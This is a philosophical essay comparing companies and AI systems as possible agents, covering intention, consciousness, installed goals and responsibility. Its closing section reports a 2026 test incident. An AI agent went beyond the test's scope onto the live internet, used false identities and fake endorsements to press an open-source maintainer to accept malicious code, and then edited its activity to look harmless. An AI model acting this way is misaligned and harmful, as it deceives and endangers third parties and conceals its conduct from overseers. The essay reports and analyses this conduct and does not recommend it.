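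However, this shows only that any attitudes the programs have are not the team's. The programs may have none. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers whose product nobody has ever worked out. The answer it displays does not supervene on anything its designers think, but few people would say the calculator believes it. To show that an AI system is an agent, List has to rely on his three conditions, and the contrast between constitution and causation does not help show that a system meets them.

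The company and the program therefore raise different questions. The employees in the workers' company certainly make judgments about electrical danger, and the dispute is about whether the company makes one as well. Nobody thinks that Deep Blue's assessment of a position was really Hsu's, but it is disputable whether it was a judgment at all. Pettit's view that a company's judgments get their content from its members' words does not help with that question. A functionalist might say that a state of the program represents the black king because it changes when the king moves and affects what the program does next. A critic could answer that the state represents a king only because the programmers interpret it that way.

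The problem of reduction also arises at another level. An AI system's attitudes, if it has them, presumably supervene on the states of its hardware and software, as a person's do on the states of her brain. We can ask whether talk of the program's beliefs adds anything to a description of its code. A theorem about voting has no bearing on that question unless the system combines the judgments of several parts.

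Even if people are only causes of what a system does, the system may not act independently of them. A remote-controlled toy car makes no decisions of its own, and neither does a shell company that does whatever its owner says. List therefore limits his claim to systems above a certain threshold of autonomy and excludes remotely piloted drones. Deep Blue was well above any such threshold in its choice of moves, since Hsu could not have dictated them. Its designers did give it the goal of winning at chess, and whether such a goal can be a system's own is a separate question.

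### Whether a company borrows its voice

Pettit also describes animals and robots as "mute", whereas companies can state what they believe and intend through people authorized to speak for them. In his view, a mute robot can still be an agent, but it is not conversable.

Conversability depends on the distinction between reporting an attitude and avowing it, so producing sentences is not enough. Suppose a woman says she intends to come to a party and then stays at home. If she was only reporting her intention, as she might report someone else's, she can say that she misread it. If she was avowing the intention, she can say only that she changed her mind. If she promised to come, she can use neither excuse. Each step exposes her to more criticism if she fails to turn up, which makes her words more credible.

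A company's officers can avow and promise on its behalf. In Pettit's example, they sign a contract to repay a debt, and shareholders who dislike the terms cannot later claim that the officers misread the company's intentions.

A company may therefore be able to respond to reasons and stand by its word, and so be conversable, only because its members can do these things. An AI system has no such members. Laukyte faces the same difficulty with moral judgment. List and Pettit hold that groups can make moral judgments through their individual members, and she concedes that this argument is not available for artificial agents.

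List answers that it only matters whether the company as a whole is conversable, however its members bring this about. He thinks conversability, like agency, is probably multiply realisable, so an AI system would need a different mechanism for it. He did not claim in 2021 that any existing AI system was truly conversable.

The first part of this answer is convincing. A person can reply to a challenge although none of her neurons can, so a whole can be conversable even if its parts are not. Companies depend on people for this, but other things may achieve it differently.

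It is less clear what the other mechanism, avowing a plan, would require of a chess program. Many chess programs display the sequence of moves they expect to play. If the program then plays something else, its opponent has no cause for complaint, because the display only reported the state of the search and did not commit the program to those moves. To avow a plan, the program would have to make an announcement that constrained its later moves, and be able to give a reason when it departed from the plan.

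Engineers could perhaps build a program like that, but Pettit's account suggests a further requirement. People who avow an intention risk their reputation, and they have a motive to keep their word because they want others to rely on them. In a company, the members supply this motive, since they would lose the benefits of incorporation if nobody trusted the company's word. A program might carry out every plan it announced without any interest in being trusted. We could rely on its word, but it is debatable whether it would have committed itself. That depends on whether commitment requires the speaker to have something to lose, or only requires that the speaker's statements reliably govern its actions. List's functionalism seems to favour the second view, provided that the program also responds to reasons.

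Laukyte suggests that robots could learn to behave correctly by observing people, although she admits that they might not understand what makes the behaviour they copy right. Such a robot's answers would come from the people it had learned from, whereas a corporation's come from its members. This would not disqualify it, since children also learn from other people how to give reasons. But the robot might learn to give good reasons that have no influence on its conduct, like the company whose press officer can defend a safety policy that its managers ignore.

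Werhane's imaginary company Robotron, which robots and computers run without human members, shows why List's answer matters. Robotron might sign a loan, miss a payment and explain why to the bank. If the bank points out a mistake in the explanation and Robotron changes its repayment plans as a result, Robotron has done what a conversable company does without relying on human members. Anyone who still denies that Robotron is conversable needs to explain what human members add to an ordinary company.

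## The firm without experience and the demand for consciousness

The human members of an ordinary company have conscious experiences, such as boredom in its meetings and worry about its debts. Most philosophers who believe in group agents think the company itself feels nothing. The American philosopher Kendy Hess describes an imaginary company of this kind, Acme, which acts on its own commitments but has no experiences. If intention requires consciousness, Acme only behaves as if it had intentions, however well organised it is.

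Suppose Acme, a paint company, has committed itself to keeping solvents out of the river beside its factory. Its engineers turn down a cheaper process because it would leak, and its buyers look for drums that seal properly. When a new manager proposes a discharge pipe, the lawyers tell him the company ruled this out years ago. Acme meets List's three conditions for an intentional agent. Its commitment also works much like a plan in Bratman's theory, because it excludes some options and leads employees to look for ways to fulfill it. But Acme feels no concern for the river and no relief when the water tests clean.

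### Intrinsic and as-if intentionality

Velasquez first objected to French's view by arguing that corporate acts begin with members. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he also objects to the idea that companies have intentions at all. This objection concerns intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way a mental state is about something. For example, a belief that the river is clean and a plan to keep it clean both have intentionality.

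As Fourie describes Velasquez's view, a person's intentionality is intrinsic because her beliefs and purposes literally exist in her conscious mind. A group of people has no such mind, so it has only as-if intentionality, even when a court treats it as having meant to cause harm.

Applied to Acme, the argument is short:

1. Something has intentions of its own only if it has a conscious mind.
2. Acme has no conscious mind. Its members have them, but their minds are not Acme's.
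3. So Acme has no intentions of its own, and people who say that it intends something are describing it as if it did.

Most defenders of group agency accept the second step. Pettit, in *Consciousness Incorporated*, treats it as a further question whether a group agent brings a new consciousness with it. So the dispute is about the first step. Deborah Tollefsen, who defends group agency, remarks that anyone who assumes that agency requires consciousness has "ruled out groups from the start". The assumption could still be right, but Velasquez needs an argument for it.

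One possible argument comes from the American philosopher John Searle, whose work on intrinsic intentionality Velasquez cites. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside receive sensible replies, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that following the right rules is not enough for understanding. Similarly, Acme's staff could follow procedures that produce sensible decisions about the river without Acme itself understanding what a river is.

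Searle's example supports Velasquez less than it appears to. The man in the room is conscious, so a lack of consciousness can't explain why he doesn't understand. A functionalist can also reply, as many of Searle's critics did, that the man is only one part of the system, so his ignorance does not show that the whole system understands nothing. He is like the clerk at Acme, who may have no idea why she is ordering a particular drum.

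Leffler's *Zombies Incorporated* defends a more careful version of the first step, on which a mental state must be one that its owner could experience, even if the owner is not experiencing it now. Leffler traces this view to Searle and to Baddorf's *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility* (2016), which argues against List, Pettit and Hess that complex groups are not morally responsible over and above their members. The view has to allow for states that are not being experienced, because a woman who plans to see her dentist on Tuesday still has that intention while she is asleep.

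However, it is hard to see what the possibility of experience contributes to her intention. Planning to see the dentist on Tuesday may feel just like planning to see him on Wednesday, if either feels like anything. The plans differ in which day she keeps free and when she leaves the house. A defender of the first step could answer that experience makes her intentions real without determining what they are about. That may be so, but humans having both experiences and intentions does not show that intentions depend on experience.

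### Principles and guilt without feeling

Hess argues that a corporate agent can act on principle without being conscious. She draws on Immanuel Kant's account of morality, in which a moral agent acts on maxims (rules of the form "in such circumstances, do this for that purpose") and rejects those it could not will everyone to follow. Acme might consider promising delivery dates it cannot meet to win contracts. A committee could point out that if every supplier did this, no customer would believe a delivery date and the promises would win no contracts. If Acme then drops the idea, and its sales staff follow the decision, it has tested a maxim and acted on the result. None of this seems to require Acme to feel anything.

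Velasquez could say that Acme has only an as-if maxim and has put it to an as-if test. Hess's case does not refute him, but it makes his position harder to defend. If the principle explains why Acme loses a contract to a less honest rival, and would explain the same thing in a person, he has to say what experience would add to the explanation. But as Leffler points out, the ability to test maxims does not follow from having beliefs and desires, and existing firms, unlike Acme, may lack it.

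Gunnar Björnsson and Hess go further in a 2017 paper. They hold that a fully fledged moral agent must be able to act freely and on moral considerations, and must also be capable of certain "reactive attitudes", especially guilt and indignation, through which people hold one another to account. They claim that companies can have states that serve the same function. After a spill, Acme might record that it broke its own commitment, compensate the people downstream, and change its procedures without waiting for a court order. If a supplier's faulty drums caused the leak, Acme might demand an explanation and refuse to deal with the supplier until it got one.

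In *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, LeBar (2019) doubts that such states are enough and uses a real apology to show why. Mitsubishi forced James Murphy, an American prisoner of war, to work in a copper mine in 1944 and 1945, in conditions that killed many prisoners. When the Japanese ambassador offered a general apology in 2009, Murphy and many other former prisoners turned their backs and left. In 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives met Murphy in Los Angeles, apologised for specific mistreatment and bowed to him. Murphy said afterwards, "I wasn't expecting so much feeling to be put into it."

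LeBar thinks the feeling conveyed the sincerity of the apology and gave Murphy the closure he sought. But it was the seven executives who had the feeling. Many writers on corporate agency accept both that companies are full members of the moral community in their own right and that members must be able to engage one another with the full range of reactive attitudes. The apology puts these two claims in tension. LeBar finds no good model of how the executives' feelings relate to the company's attitude, and he doesn't claim to have fully resolved the tension.

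One of the executives, Hikari Kimura, told Murphy that he felt "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being". Mitsubishi is not a human being, so Kimura seems to have been speaking at least partly for himself. That supports LeBar's suspicion that the most important part of the company's apology came from individuals rather than from the company itself.

The criticism is about moral agency, but the same events are fairly good evidence of intention. Mitsubishi would apologise only if it was sure beforehand that Murphy would accept, and it insisted that the press stay out of the room. A Japanese writer arranged the meeting, but Mitsubishi set these terms. They suggest an agent with a plan, and would do so equally if the executives had felt nothing. Mitsubishi could still have intended to make a cold apology, even if it might have been worthless to Murphy.

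### Companies as zombies

Leffler combines the demand for consciousness with an argument about what we owe to companies. He calls something a "standard agent" if it has the same type of psychology and mental states as a human being. He argues that we owe standard agents an important kind of moral concern that we do not owe to companies, so companies are not standard agents.

Leffler supports the claim about companies with two examples. In the first, a president must settle a national wage dispute. Workers want a raise so that they can live better, and companies want to keep the money to invest. The two outcomes would satisfy desires equally and have no other important effects. Leffler thinks the president should obviously side with the workers. In the second, a man drives an extremely wasteful car and loudly denies climate change. It would be monstrous to kill him for this, but it is permissible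 to shut down a coal company that does the same damage and spreads the same misinformation.

According to Leffler, companies are like philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function just as we do but have no experiences. He thinks this lack of experience explains both why companies matter less than people and why they are not standard agents.

Leffler agrees with functionalists that the beliefs, desires and points of view they find in companies are "the rudiments of an important form of agency", which becomes more sophisticated as companies acquire more complex functions. He also says that his argument leaves the question of corporate moral agency mostly open, so a company might be a fit target for praise and blame without being conscious. But he agrees with Velasquez's side that companies have no mental states at all and only mimic agents that do. So he thinks Acme has something important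 in common with a person who wants to protect the river, but it does not literally intend to protect it.

The examples about moral concern do not support that last claim. If Acme feels nothing, it doesn't suffer when a court closes it. That is enough to explain why closing it is not like killing someone, without assuming that Acme has no intentions. List and Pettit also think that companies should have fewer rights than people, but they hold that an oil company can be responsible for its spills. One can accept everything Leffler says about the wage dispute and the coal company and still think that both companies intended what they did.

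If zombies are conceivable, something could have all of a person's functional states without any experience. Whether it would also lack intentions depends on whether intentions are functional states, which functionalists and their critics dispute. Leffler therefore still needs his premise that a mental state must be one its owner could experience, which the zombie example does not establish.

Leffler allows that companies may be morally "notable", meaning we should take some note of them but may let our own interests decide how. They are not "respectable" like people, whose status limits what we may do to them in our own interests. He wonders whether IKEA might be notable in the way the pyramids are. He also thinks we may sometimes blame a company as a bluff, much as parents blame a child for eating sweets it could not resist, in the hope of better behaviour later. Blaming Acme for a spill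 might lead its managers to set up an office that reviews past mistakes. If blame can be a bluff, the fact that people blame a company is poor evidence that they think it has intentions.

### Why companies probably have no experiences

The argument so far has assumed that companies are not conscious. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) gives reasons for thinking so, after distinguishing two meanings of "consciousness". The first is awareness, which means having information and being able to use and report it. List thinks that companies literally have awareness. For example, we can ask what the FBI was aware of during an investigation, and he says that his university in a sense goes to sleep during vacations and wakes up if there is a scandal. The second is experience, which means that there is something it is like to be the thing in question.

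To find out whether a company has experiences, we need a principle that connects them with something we can observe. List considers several candidates and what each implies for groups. Most of them have implications for AI systems too:

| Experience goes with | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Any intentional agency | Yes, if it is an agent | Yes, if it is an agent |
| Thoughts about one's own mental states | Possible | Possible |
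| A living brain like a mammal's | No | No |
| Any information processing | Yes, at least slightly | Yes, at least slightly |
| A "global workspace" that gathers information and shares it across the system | Possible | Possible |
| Highly integrated information | Probably not | Depends on the hardware |

List finds problems with most of these. The first would make even a thermostat conscious if thermostats count as agents, the second threatens to exclude many animals, and the third does not explain what is special about brains. He worries that global workspace theory explains awareness but only stipulates that experience comes with it. He relies instead on integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators. List considers it one of the more promising theories but stresses that it is controversial.

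According to this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another, which Tononi measures by a quantity called Φ (phi). List uses a simplified version from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. For example, a system might consist of on-off switches, with a rule that determines their next positions from their present ones. To calculate Φ, one divides the switches into two sets, A and B, keeps A's present positions fixed, sets B's at random, and measures how uncertain A's next positions become. This uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(Y_A | X_A), where X_A is A's present state and Y_A is its next state. One then does the same with A and B exchanged, and adds the results. Φ is the total for the division at which the two sets depend on each other least, relative to the size of the smaller set.

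There is only one way to divide two switches. If each switch reverses its own position at every step, its next position does not depend on the other switch, and Φ is zero. If each switch copies the other's last position, setting one at random makes the other's next position completely uncertain. That is one bit of uncertainty in each direction, so Φ is two bits.

List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in a company. Large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units, so Acme's factory and its sales office could each carry on for some time with little input from the other. Even on the board, if some directors began to behave at random, the others would respond sensibly and keep some order. Finally, most of the information processing happens inside people's heads, and comparatively little information passes between them. List concludes that a company's Φ would be far below that of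 a mouse's brain.

The theory also includes an "exclusion postulate", which says that when one system contains another, only the level with the highest Φ is conscious. Each director's brain presumably has a higher Φ than the board, so the directors are conscious and the board is not. This would rule out a conscious company even if its Φ were substantial. Strangely, the postulate also implies that if the directors became integrated enough for the board's Φ to exceed that of their brains, the board would become conscious and the directors would stop being conscious.

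The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the postulate and argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. He points out that the country exchanges vast amounts of information, monitors itself and has long responded to its surroundings. List replies that this is integration in an informal sense, and that the country's Φ would still be low. Kramer's *What it might be like to be a group agent* calls List's rejection of group consciousness "too quick" and argues that groups could in principle integrate information in the way that consciousness may require. List also allows for this in science-fiction cases, but his argument concerns existing companies and states. For those it seems plausible, if something like integrated information theory is correct.

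### What people are willing to say about companies

In a 2008 study, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz compared statements that a company intends something with statements that it feels something. According to List, participants were much more willing to attribute intentions to groups than to attribute conscious feelings to them. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian later found signs that resistance to attributing feelings to groups varies between cultures.

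Velasquez cannot easily claim that he is only spelling out the ordinary meaning of "intend" if, as these findings suggest, ordinary speakers apply the word to things they think feel nothing. But he could reply that the participants took such statements as shorthand or a useful fiction, and their willingness to agree with them does not rule this out.

The findings are much less relevant to whether companies have intentions or feelings. People in one country might be more willing than people in another to say that a company feels regret, but that would not show that companies in the first country have more feelings. Leffler thinks widely shared intuitions deserve extra weight, as reports of an event do when many people saw it. But witnesses' reports deserve that weight because the event affected what they saw, and nobody has explained how a company's experiences, or its lack of them, would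 affect what people say about it in a survey.

The same limits apply to surveys about machines. If most users of a chatbot said it had feelings, we would learn how they use the word "feeling" and perhaps how they were likely to treat the chatbot. But we would learn little about the chatbot itself, especially if it had learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

### Whether the demand affects companies and machines equally

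Velasquez's first step applies to anything, so an AI system without experiences would, like Acme, have only as-if intentions, even if it planned and kept to its plans. The two cases differ at the second step, because few people think that Acme is conscious, whereas researchers disagree about AI systems. List called the idea of conscious AI "very hypothetical" in 2021 but did not rule it out, and the main theories disagree about what it would require, as the table shows.

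Integrated information theory treats the two cases differently. Acme contains conscious people, so the exclusion postulate counts against Acme itself being conscious. An AI system has no conscious parts, as far as anyone knows, so the postulate gives no similar reason to deny that the whole system is conscious. Robotron, the company run entirely by machines, could therefore be conscious if its parts were closely enough connected, while a human company with the same rules and the same Φ could not. If we add Velasquez's first step, Robotron might intend to repay its loan, while the human company, because its members have minds of their own, would only behave as if it did.

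Φ also depends on the physical system, not on the program it runs. List notes that Φ tends to be higher in systems with many feedback loops and can be zero in systems where signals travel only forwards. The same AI program might therefore have a high Φ on one machine and a low Φ on another. On Velasquez's view, the program could then intend to send a message on the first machine and only seem to intend it on the second, even though it followed the same steps and sent the same message on both.

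Someone convinced that intention requires experience can accept these results. But the results are awkward for anyone who wants to use intention to explain or predict what a company or machine does, because on this view two systems could plan and act in exactly the same way and only one would have intentions.

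## The robot with goals chosen by its makers

Suppose engineers build a robot to keep a hospital's wards stocked with blankets. It counts the stock every evening, reserves a lift for two in the morning and recharges beforehand so it can make the trip. It reconsiders this plan only if something goes wrong, such as the lift breaking down. One night the storeroom is empty, so the robot takes forty blankets from a ward where patients are asleep and puts them on another ward's shelves. The engineers never thought of this, but they gave the robot the goal of filling the shelves.

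If a machine can intend anything, this robot intended to take the blankets. It seems to meet List's three conditions for an intentional agent, and its plan settles what it will do and guides its later conduct, as Bratman's theory requires. Whether the robot is answerable for leaving the patients cold that night is a separate question. Some philosophers think it could not be, because somebody else chose its goals, but the same argument might excuse companies, since their founders choose their goals.

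### Goals that an agent cannot give up

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can perceive its surroundings, learn, and act without an operator. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, point out that philosophers usually require more. On one account they cite, an autonomous agent can reflect critically on its desires and endorse or change them in light of its values. The blanket robot is autonomous only in the engineers' sense.

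People who deny that robots can be responsible often point to a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, but engineers can reply that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by granting, for the sake of argument, that robots could have intentions, consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible because of how it acquired them.

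They rely on an example from the American philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires psychologists to work out Ann's values and brainwashers to install them in Beth and erase any competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann does, and if she reflects on her new values, she endorses them. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history.

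Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values for brainwashers to erase. Mele therefore also imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. He calls such values "compelled" if the agent's psychology prevents it from doing anything that would enable it to give them up, and if the agent did not arrange this itself.

Hakli and Mäkelä apply this idea to robots roughly as follows:

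1. A robot needs some goal that its makers have programmed, such as a reward function to maximise. Otherwise it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn.
2. The robot cannot give up this goal, and it did not arrange to be unable to.
3. The goal is therefore compelled, so the robot does not hold it autonomously.
4. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some extent.
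5. The robot's responsibility for actions that stem from this goal is therefore undermined.

Hakli and Mäkelä think learning does not solve the problem. The blanket robot might learn to leave occupied wards alone because nurses keep taking the blankets back, but it would still be learning how to keep shelves full. They contrast the robot with a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and, after a crisis, becomes a peace activist. This is easy to believe of a human, but they doubt that we can even imagine it of a robot.

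The argument depends heavily on its second step, which is not obviously true of all robots. Engineers often use a reward function only to train a system, and the goals that guide the trained system may differ from the one they rewarded.

Humans also have goals they did not choose and cannot give up. Nobody chooses to dislike pain, and the dislike guides much of what we learn as children. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the comparison with genes and upbringing, and answer that the kind of outside influence matters, not whether there is any. But they also say that a compelled value need not come from an agent, so they cannot distinguish us from robots simply by saying that nobody designed us.

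A better answer might be that people have many, often conflicting, drives and can use some of them to revise others. The mercenary's unease about killing gave him a reason to question his father's values. The blanket robot has only one basic goal, so nothing in it could give it a reason to question that goal. If so, the problem is having a single fixed goal, and a robot with several installed goals might avoid it. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) replies to Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories make such agents harder to design.

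### Whether members free a company or control it

Hakli and Mäkelä also deny that companies are morally responsible in their own right, but for a different reason. People create a group to serve some purpose, which becomes the core of the group's values. They also give it a procedure for making decisions and reflecting on them. Even the gap between a group's attitudes and its members' attitudes is part of the members' design. In the workers' company, for example, the employees themselves adopted the premise-based procedure that committed the company to a sacrifice they all opposed.

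A group can act only through its members, who keep control over their own parts in its actions. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that a group is a dependent agent and that it would be unfair to blame it in its own right. A robot, by contrast, can eventually operate without its makers, so Hakli and Mäkelä need Mele's cases for their argument about robots.

Some writers suggest that people and machines working together can form a "hybrid" agent, in which the machine bears part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) reject this in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. On this view, the blanket robot could not share the hospital's blame.

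In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) agrees that designing an agent is like manipulating it, but thinks companies can still be responsible. He distinguishes limiting what someone can choose from controlling how they choose. Suppose X wants Z to suffer, and will secretly intervene if Y is about to do anything that spares Z. Y steals Z's identity unprompted. Y may well be responsible, since he did what he wanted. But if X had secretly planted the desire to harm Z in Y's mind, Y would not be responsible, even though nobody would have stopped him from acting differently.

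Courtenage thinks a machine's design works like the planted desire. The makers have to shape the machine's goals and how it chooses, because otherwise they could not rely on it to do what they built it for.

Companies have designs too, such as a charter that commits a university to education. But a company's members have wills that its founders did not design. Directors who come to care about the environment, for example, can rewrite the company's policies. Courtenage holds that only total manipulation excuses an agent, so a company's design does not excuse the company. A machine has developers and users, but they are not parts of it, and their freedom does not make the machine free. Companies are therefore stronger candidates for responsibility than machines.

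Courtenage considers several ways in which a machine might escape its design. It could choose at random, but its designers would have built in the randomness, and the machine need not have intended an action that results from a random choice. It could rewrite its own code, but it would judge the changes by standards that came from the original code. He takes the idea of a "weak" design more seriously. Engineers might tell a robot only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn from happy people how to do this. He concedes that such a robot might be free enough to be responsible, although he does not say how weak the design would have to be. If he is right, a machine is not excused from responsibility merely because it was designed.

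A company acts through people with wills of their own. Courtenage concludes that this makes the company partly free, while Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it puts the company under other agents' control. Who is right depends on whether we should think of members as parts of the company or as outsiders who use it. If we accept French's account or List and Pettit's, Courtenage's view seems better for ordinary companies, because when directors change a policy by the authorised procedure, their votes are how the company changes its mind. Hakli and Mäkelä's description fits a shell company better, because its owner dictates every decision.

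### Reasons for blaming a company

Another question is what we achieve by holding a company or a machine responsible. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) examine the moral reasons people give for and against blaming companies, and argue that none of them helps with AI.

Pettit, for example, argues that holding a company responsible gives its shareholders a reason to keep a check on the board and the managers. Bhargava and Velasquez object that this punishes innocent people, and add that it would not work on a machine. The blanket robot has no shareholders, so fining it would not give anyone inside it a reason to improve its conduct. The common objection that a fine may hurt innocent people, such as a company's cleaners, does not apply to the robot either, because there are no people inside it.

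Bhargava and Velasquez reject some other arguments outright, including Pettit's worry that some harms will leave a shortfall of blame if only individuals can be responsible. They reply that a bad event does not come with a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear.

These points are about the effects and fairness of blame, so they do not bear on intention. The robot may have intended to take the blankets even if punishing it would be pointless.

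Bhargava and Velasquez then assume for the sake of argument that companies have beliefs and intentions, although Velasquez denies this elsewhere. They argue that if the members who brought about a bad act are to blame for it, the company has an excuse, because it could only do what they made it do. They compare the company to a person who is bound to commit a crime because an evil neuroscientist has altered their brain. They also argue that if none of those members is to blame, the right beliefs and intentions are still not enough to show that the company performed the act.

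An AI system does not need this excuse, since it does not act through people. Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that it would be better to argue directly that AI systems are responsible than to start from companies. But anyone making that argument would still have to answer Hakli and Mäkelä, who in effect treat the engineers as the neuroscientist.

The comparison with the neuroscientist does not fit every company because it assumes that members put their own beliefs, desires and intentions into the company. In the workers' company, no employee wanted to give up the pay rise, so none of them already had the company's intention to do so.

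To show how companies differ from machines, Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a racist programmer who writes a system for approving mortgages. He later gives up his racist beliefs, but the system goes on discriminating. They say a racist group would change if all its members gave up their racist beliefs. This seems too optimistic, because a discriminatory lending rule could stay in a bank's manual until somebody noticed it. But the bank's members could then remove the rule, whereas the mortgage system has no members to reform it.

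This example has some bearing on intention, although Bhargava and Velasquez do not use it to discuss intention. If somebody says that the system "means to" turn down black applicants, that description can't be shorthand for what the programmer now wants. The description may still be only a useful fiction, because a simple scoring formula could produce the same decisions without anything that plays the role of a goal.

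### Parents and their adult children

List, who thinks that both companies and AI systems could be responsible, rejects the idea that responsibility for a machine's conduct must always lead back to its makers. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, he extends his comparison of designers with parents to responsibility. Parents are not normally responsible for what their adult children do, and similarly, helping to create a system does not automatically make a designer responsible for its conduct.

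The analogy works well as an argument about who acted. The engineers did not take the blankets, just as the father did not commit the mercenary's killings. The analogy works less well as an argument about whether the robot is responsible, because grown children can usually reject their parents' values. If the father had used a technique that left his son permanently unable to question those values, we would probably blame the son less for the killings, but we would have just as much reason to say that he meant to kill.

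List's three conditions for being fit to be held responsible are moral agency, knowledge and control. The blanket robot arguably has control, since it could have left the blankets where they were. It may lack knowledge if it has no way to find out that the patients will be cold. It isn't a moral agent, because it never considers whether it is wrong to take blankets from people who are asleep. List would therefore agree with Hakli and Mäkelä that this robot is not responsible, but he thinks engineers could in principle build one that is.

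He suggests two ways of doing so. Engineers could program moral rules into a system, which would make its behaviour easier to verify, but moral rules are very hard to write precisely. Or they could train it on many examples of good decisions, which might capture human judgment better but would be harder to check in advance. Neither method would satisfy Hakli and Mäkelä, because the engineers would then be choosing the robot's moral character as well as its goals.

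It is not clear what List's conditions imply about Beth. He mentions brainwashed people as possible examples of agents without the information they need to judge their choices, but Beth may know as much about the alternatives to philosophy as she ever did. His control condition excludes some psychological obstacles, but he does not say whether installed values are among them. List assumes that his conditions are sufficient, "perhaps after suitable fine-tuning", and Hakli and Mäkelä could say that this fine-tuning should add a condition about the agent's history.

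### Free will with installed goals

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) deals more directly with where an agent's goals come from. List holds that an agent has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative courses of action to choose from, and has causal control over what it does.

A robot that runs a deterministic program seems to have no alternatives, because the exact state of its circuits fixes what it does next. List replies that what is possible for the robot depends on the level at which we describe it. Many different circuit states fit the description that it wants the shelves full and believes the storeroom is empty. Some of these states may lead it to take blankets from another ward and others to call a nurse, so at the level of its beliefs and goals, it could do either.

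This shows that alternatives are compatible with determinism in one sense, but not that the robot makes a choice. A rough description of today's weather is also compatible with several kinds of weather tomorrow. List needs his other conditions to distinguish choosing from merely having more than one possible future.

An agent has causal control over what it does only if its intention makes the difference to what it does. The robot's intention to take the blankets made the difference if the robot would not have taken them without that intention, and would still have taken them in similar circumstances with it. The exact state of the robot's circuits is usually too detailed to be the cause in this sense, as are the individual votes in a large company.

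List does not think every machine that picks from a set of options has free will. A rule that assigns a move to every position explains a simple chess computer's play just as well as talk of choice does, so he considers it an over-interpretation to say the computer has free will. The blanket robot would lack free will for the same reason if a short list of rules could explain everything it does. List sets out criteria for free will but does not try to settle whether any current AI system meets them.

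His account does not require an agent to have chosen its own goals. He points out that judges deciding whether someone acted freely distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and do not ask whether the defendant controlled everything that formed their character. If judges required such control, nobody would ever be legally responsible. This does not refute Hakli and Mäkelä, who require only that the agent's values not be compelled in Mele's sense, not that the agent control its whole history.

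Beth seems to meet all three of List's conditions for free will. She intends to work, she could take the day off, and she works because she intends to. But List thinks free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Great apes, for example, plausibly have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. He could therefore say that Beth acts freely and leave open whether anyone may blame her. His account is a good answer to the claim that installed goals rule out free choice, but whether they rule out responsibility remains in dispute.

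### Whether installed goals are the robot's own

Mele's cases of manipulation work only if the victim has intentions. The dean wants Beth to devote herself to philosophy, and he has failed if she does the work without being devoted to it. Since a compelled goal is still a goal, Hakli and Mäkelä cannot use their argument to show that robots intend nothing, and they do not try to. Courtenage likewise treats intentionality and control as separate conditions, and says that a machine's internal states can play the same role as a company's beliefs and desires. His argument that a company's members free it from its design makes the case for responsibility stronger for companies than for machines, but it does not do the same for intention.

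People often acquire goals from others and still hold them as their own, as when a woman loves music because her mother taught her to. So the fact that engineers chose the goal of full shelves does not show, as a critic might still claim, that the goal belongs to them and the robot only serves it. For a functionalist, the robot has the goal if one of its states now plays the role of a goal, for example by leading it to look for blankets elsewhere when the storeroom is empty. If the engineers lost all interest in the hospital and the robot went on filling shelves, we could not explain its behaviour by what they wanted at the time.

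Unlike a remote-controlled machine, the robot worked out for itself how to achieve the goal its engineers had chosen. That is enough to make the plan the robot's own, if robots can have plans at all. Velasquez would say that robots cannot have plans without a conscious mind, but that objection would apply equally to a robot that had chosen its own goals.

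## The AI model that approached a software maintainer under false identities

In July 2026, a real AI agent took a much more elaborate route than the imaginary blanket robot's towards a goal that people had set for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 test runs, and these actions were aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

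AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 attempted the challenge 43 times, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which the model went beyond the intended scope.

In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The Record, a news site, reports that the agent also timed false endorsements to look like independent opinions.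 The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

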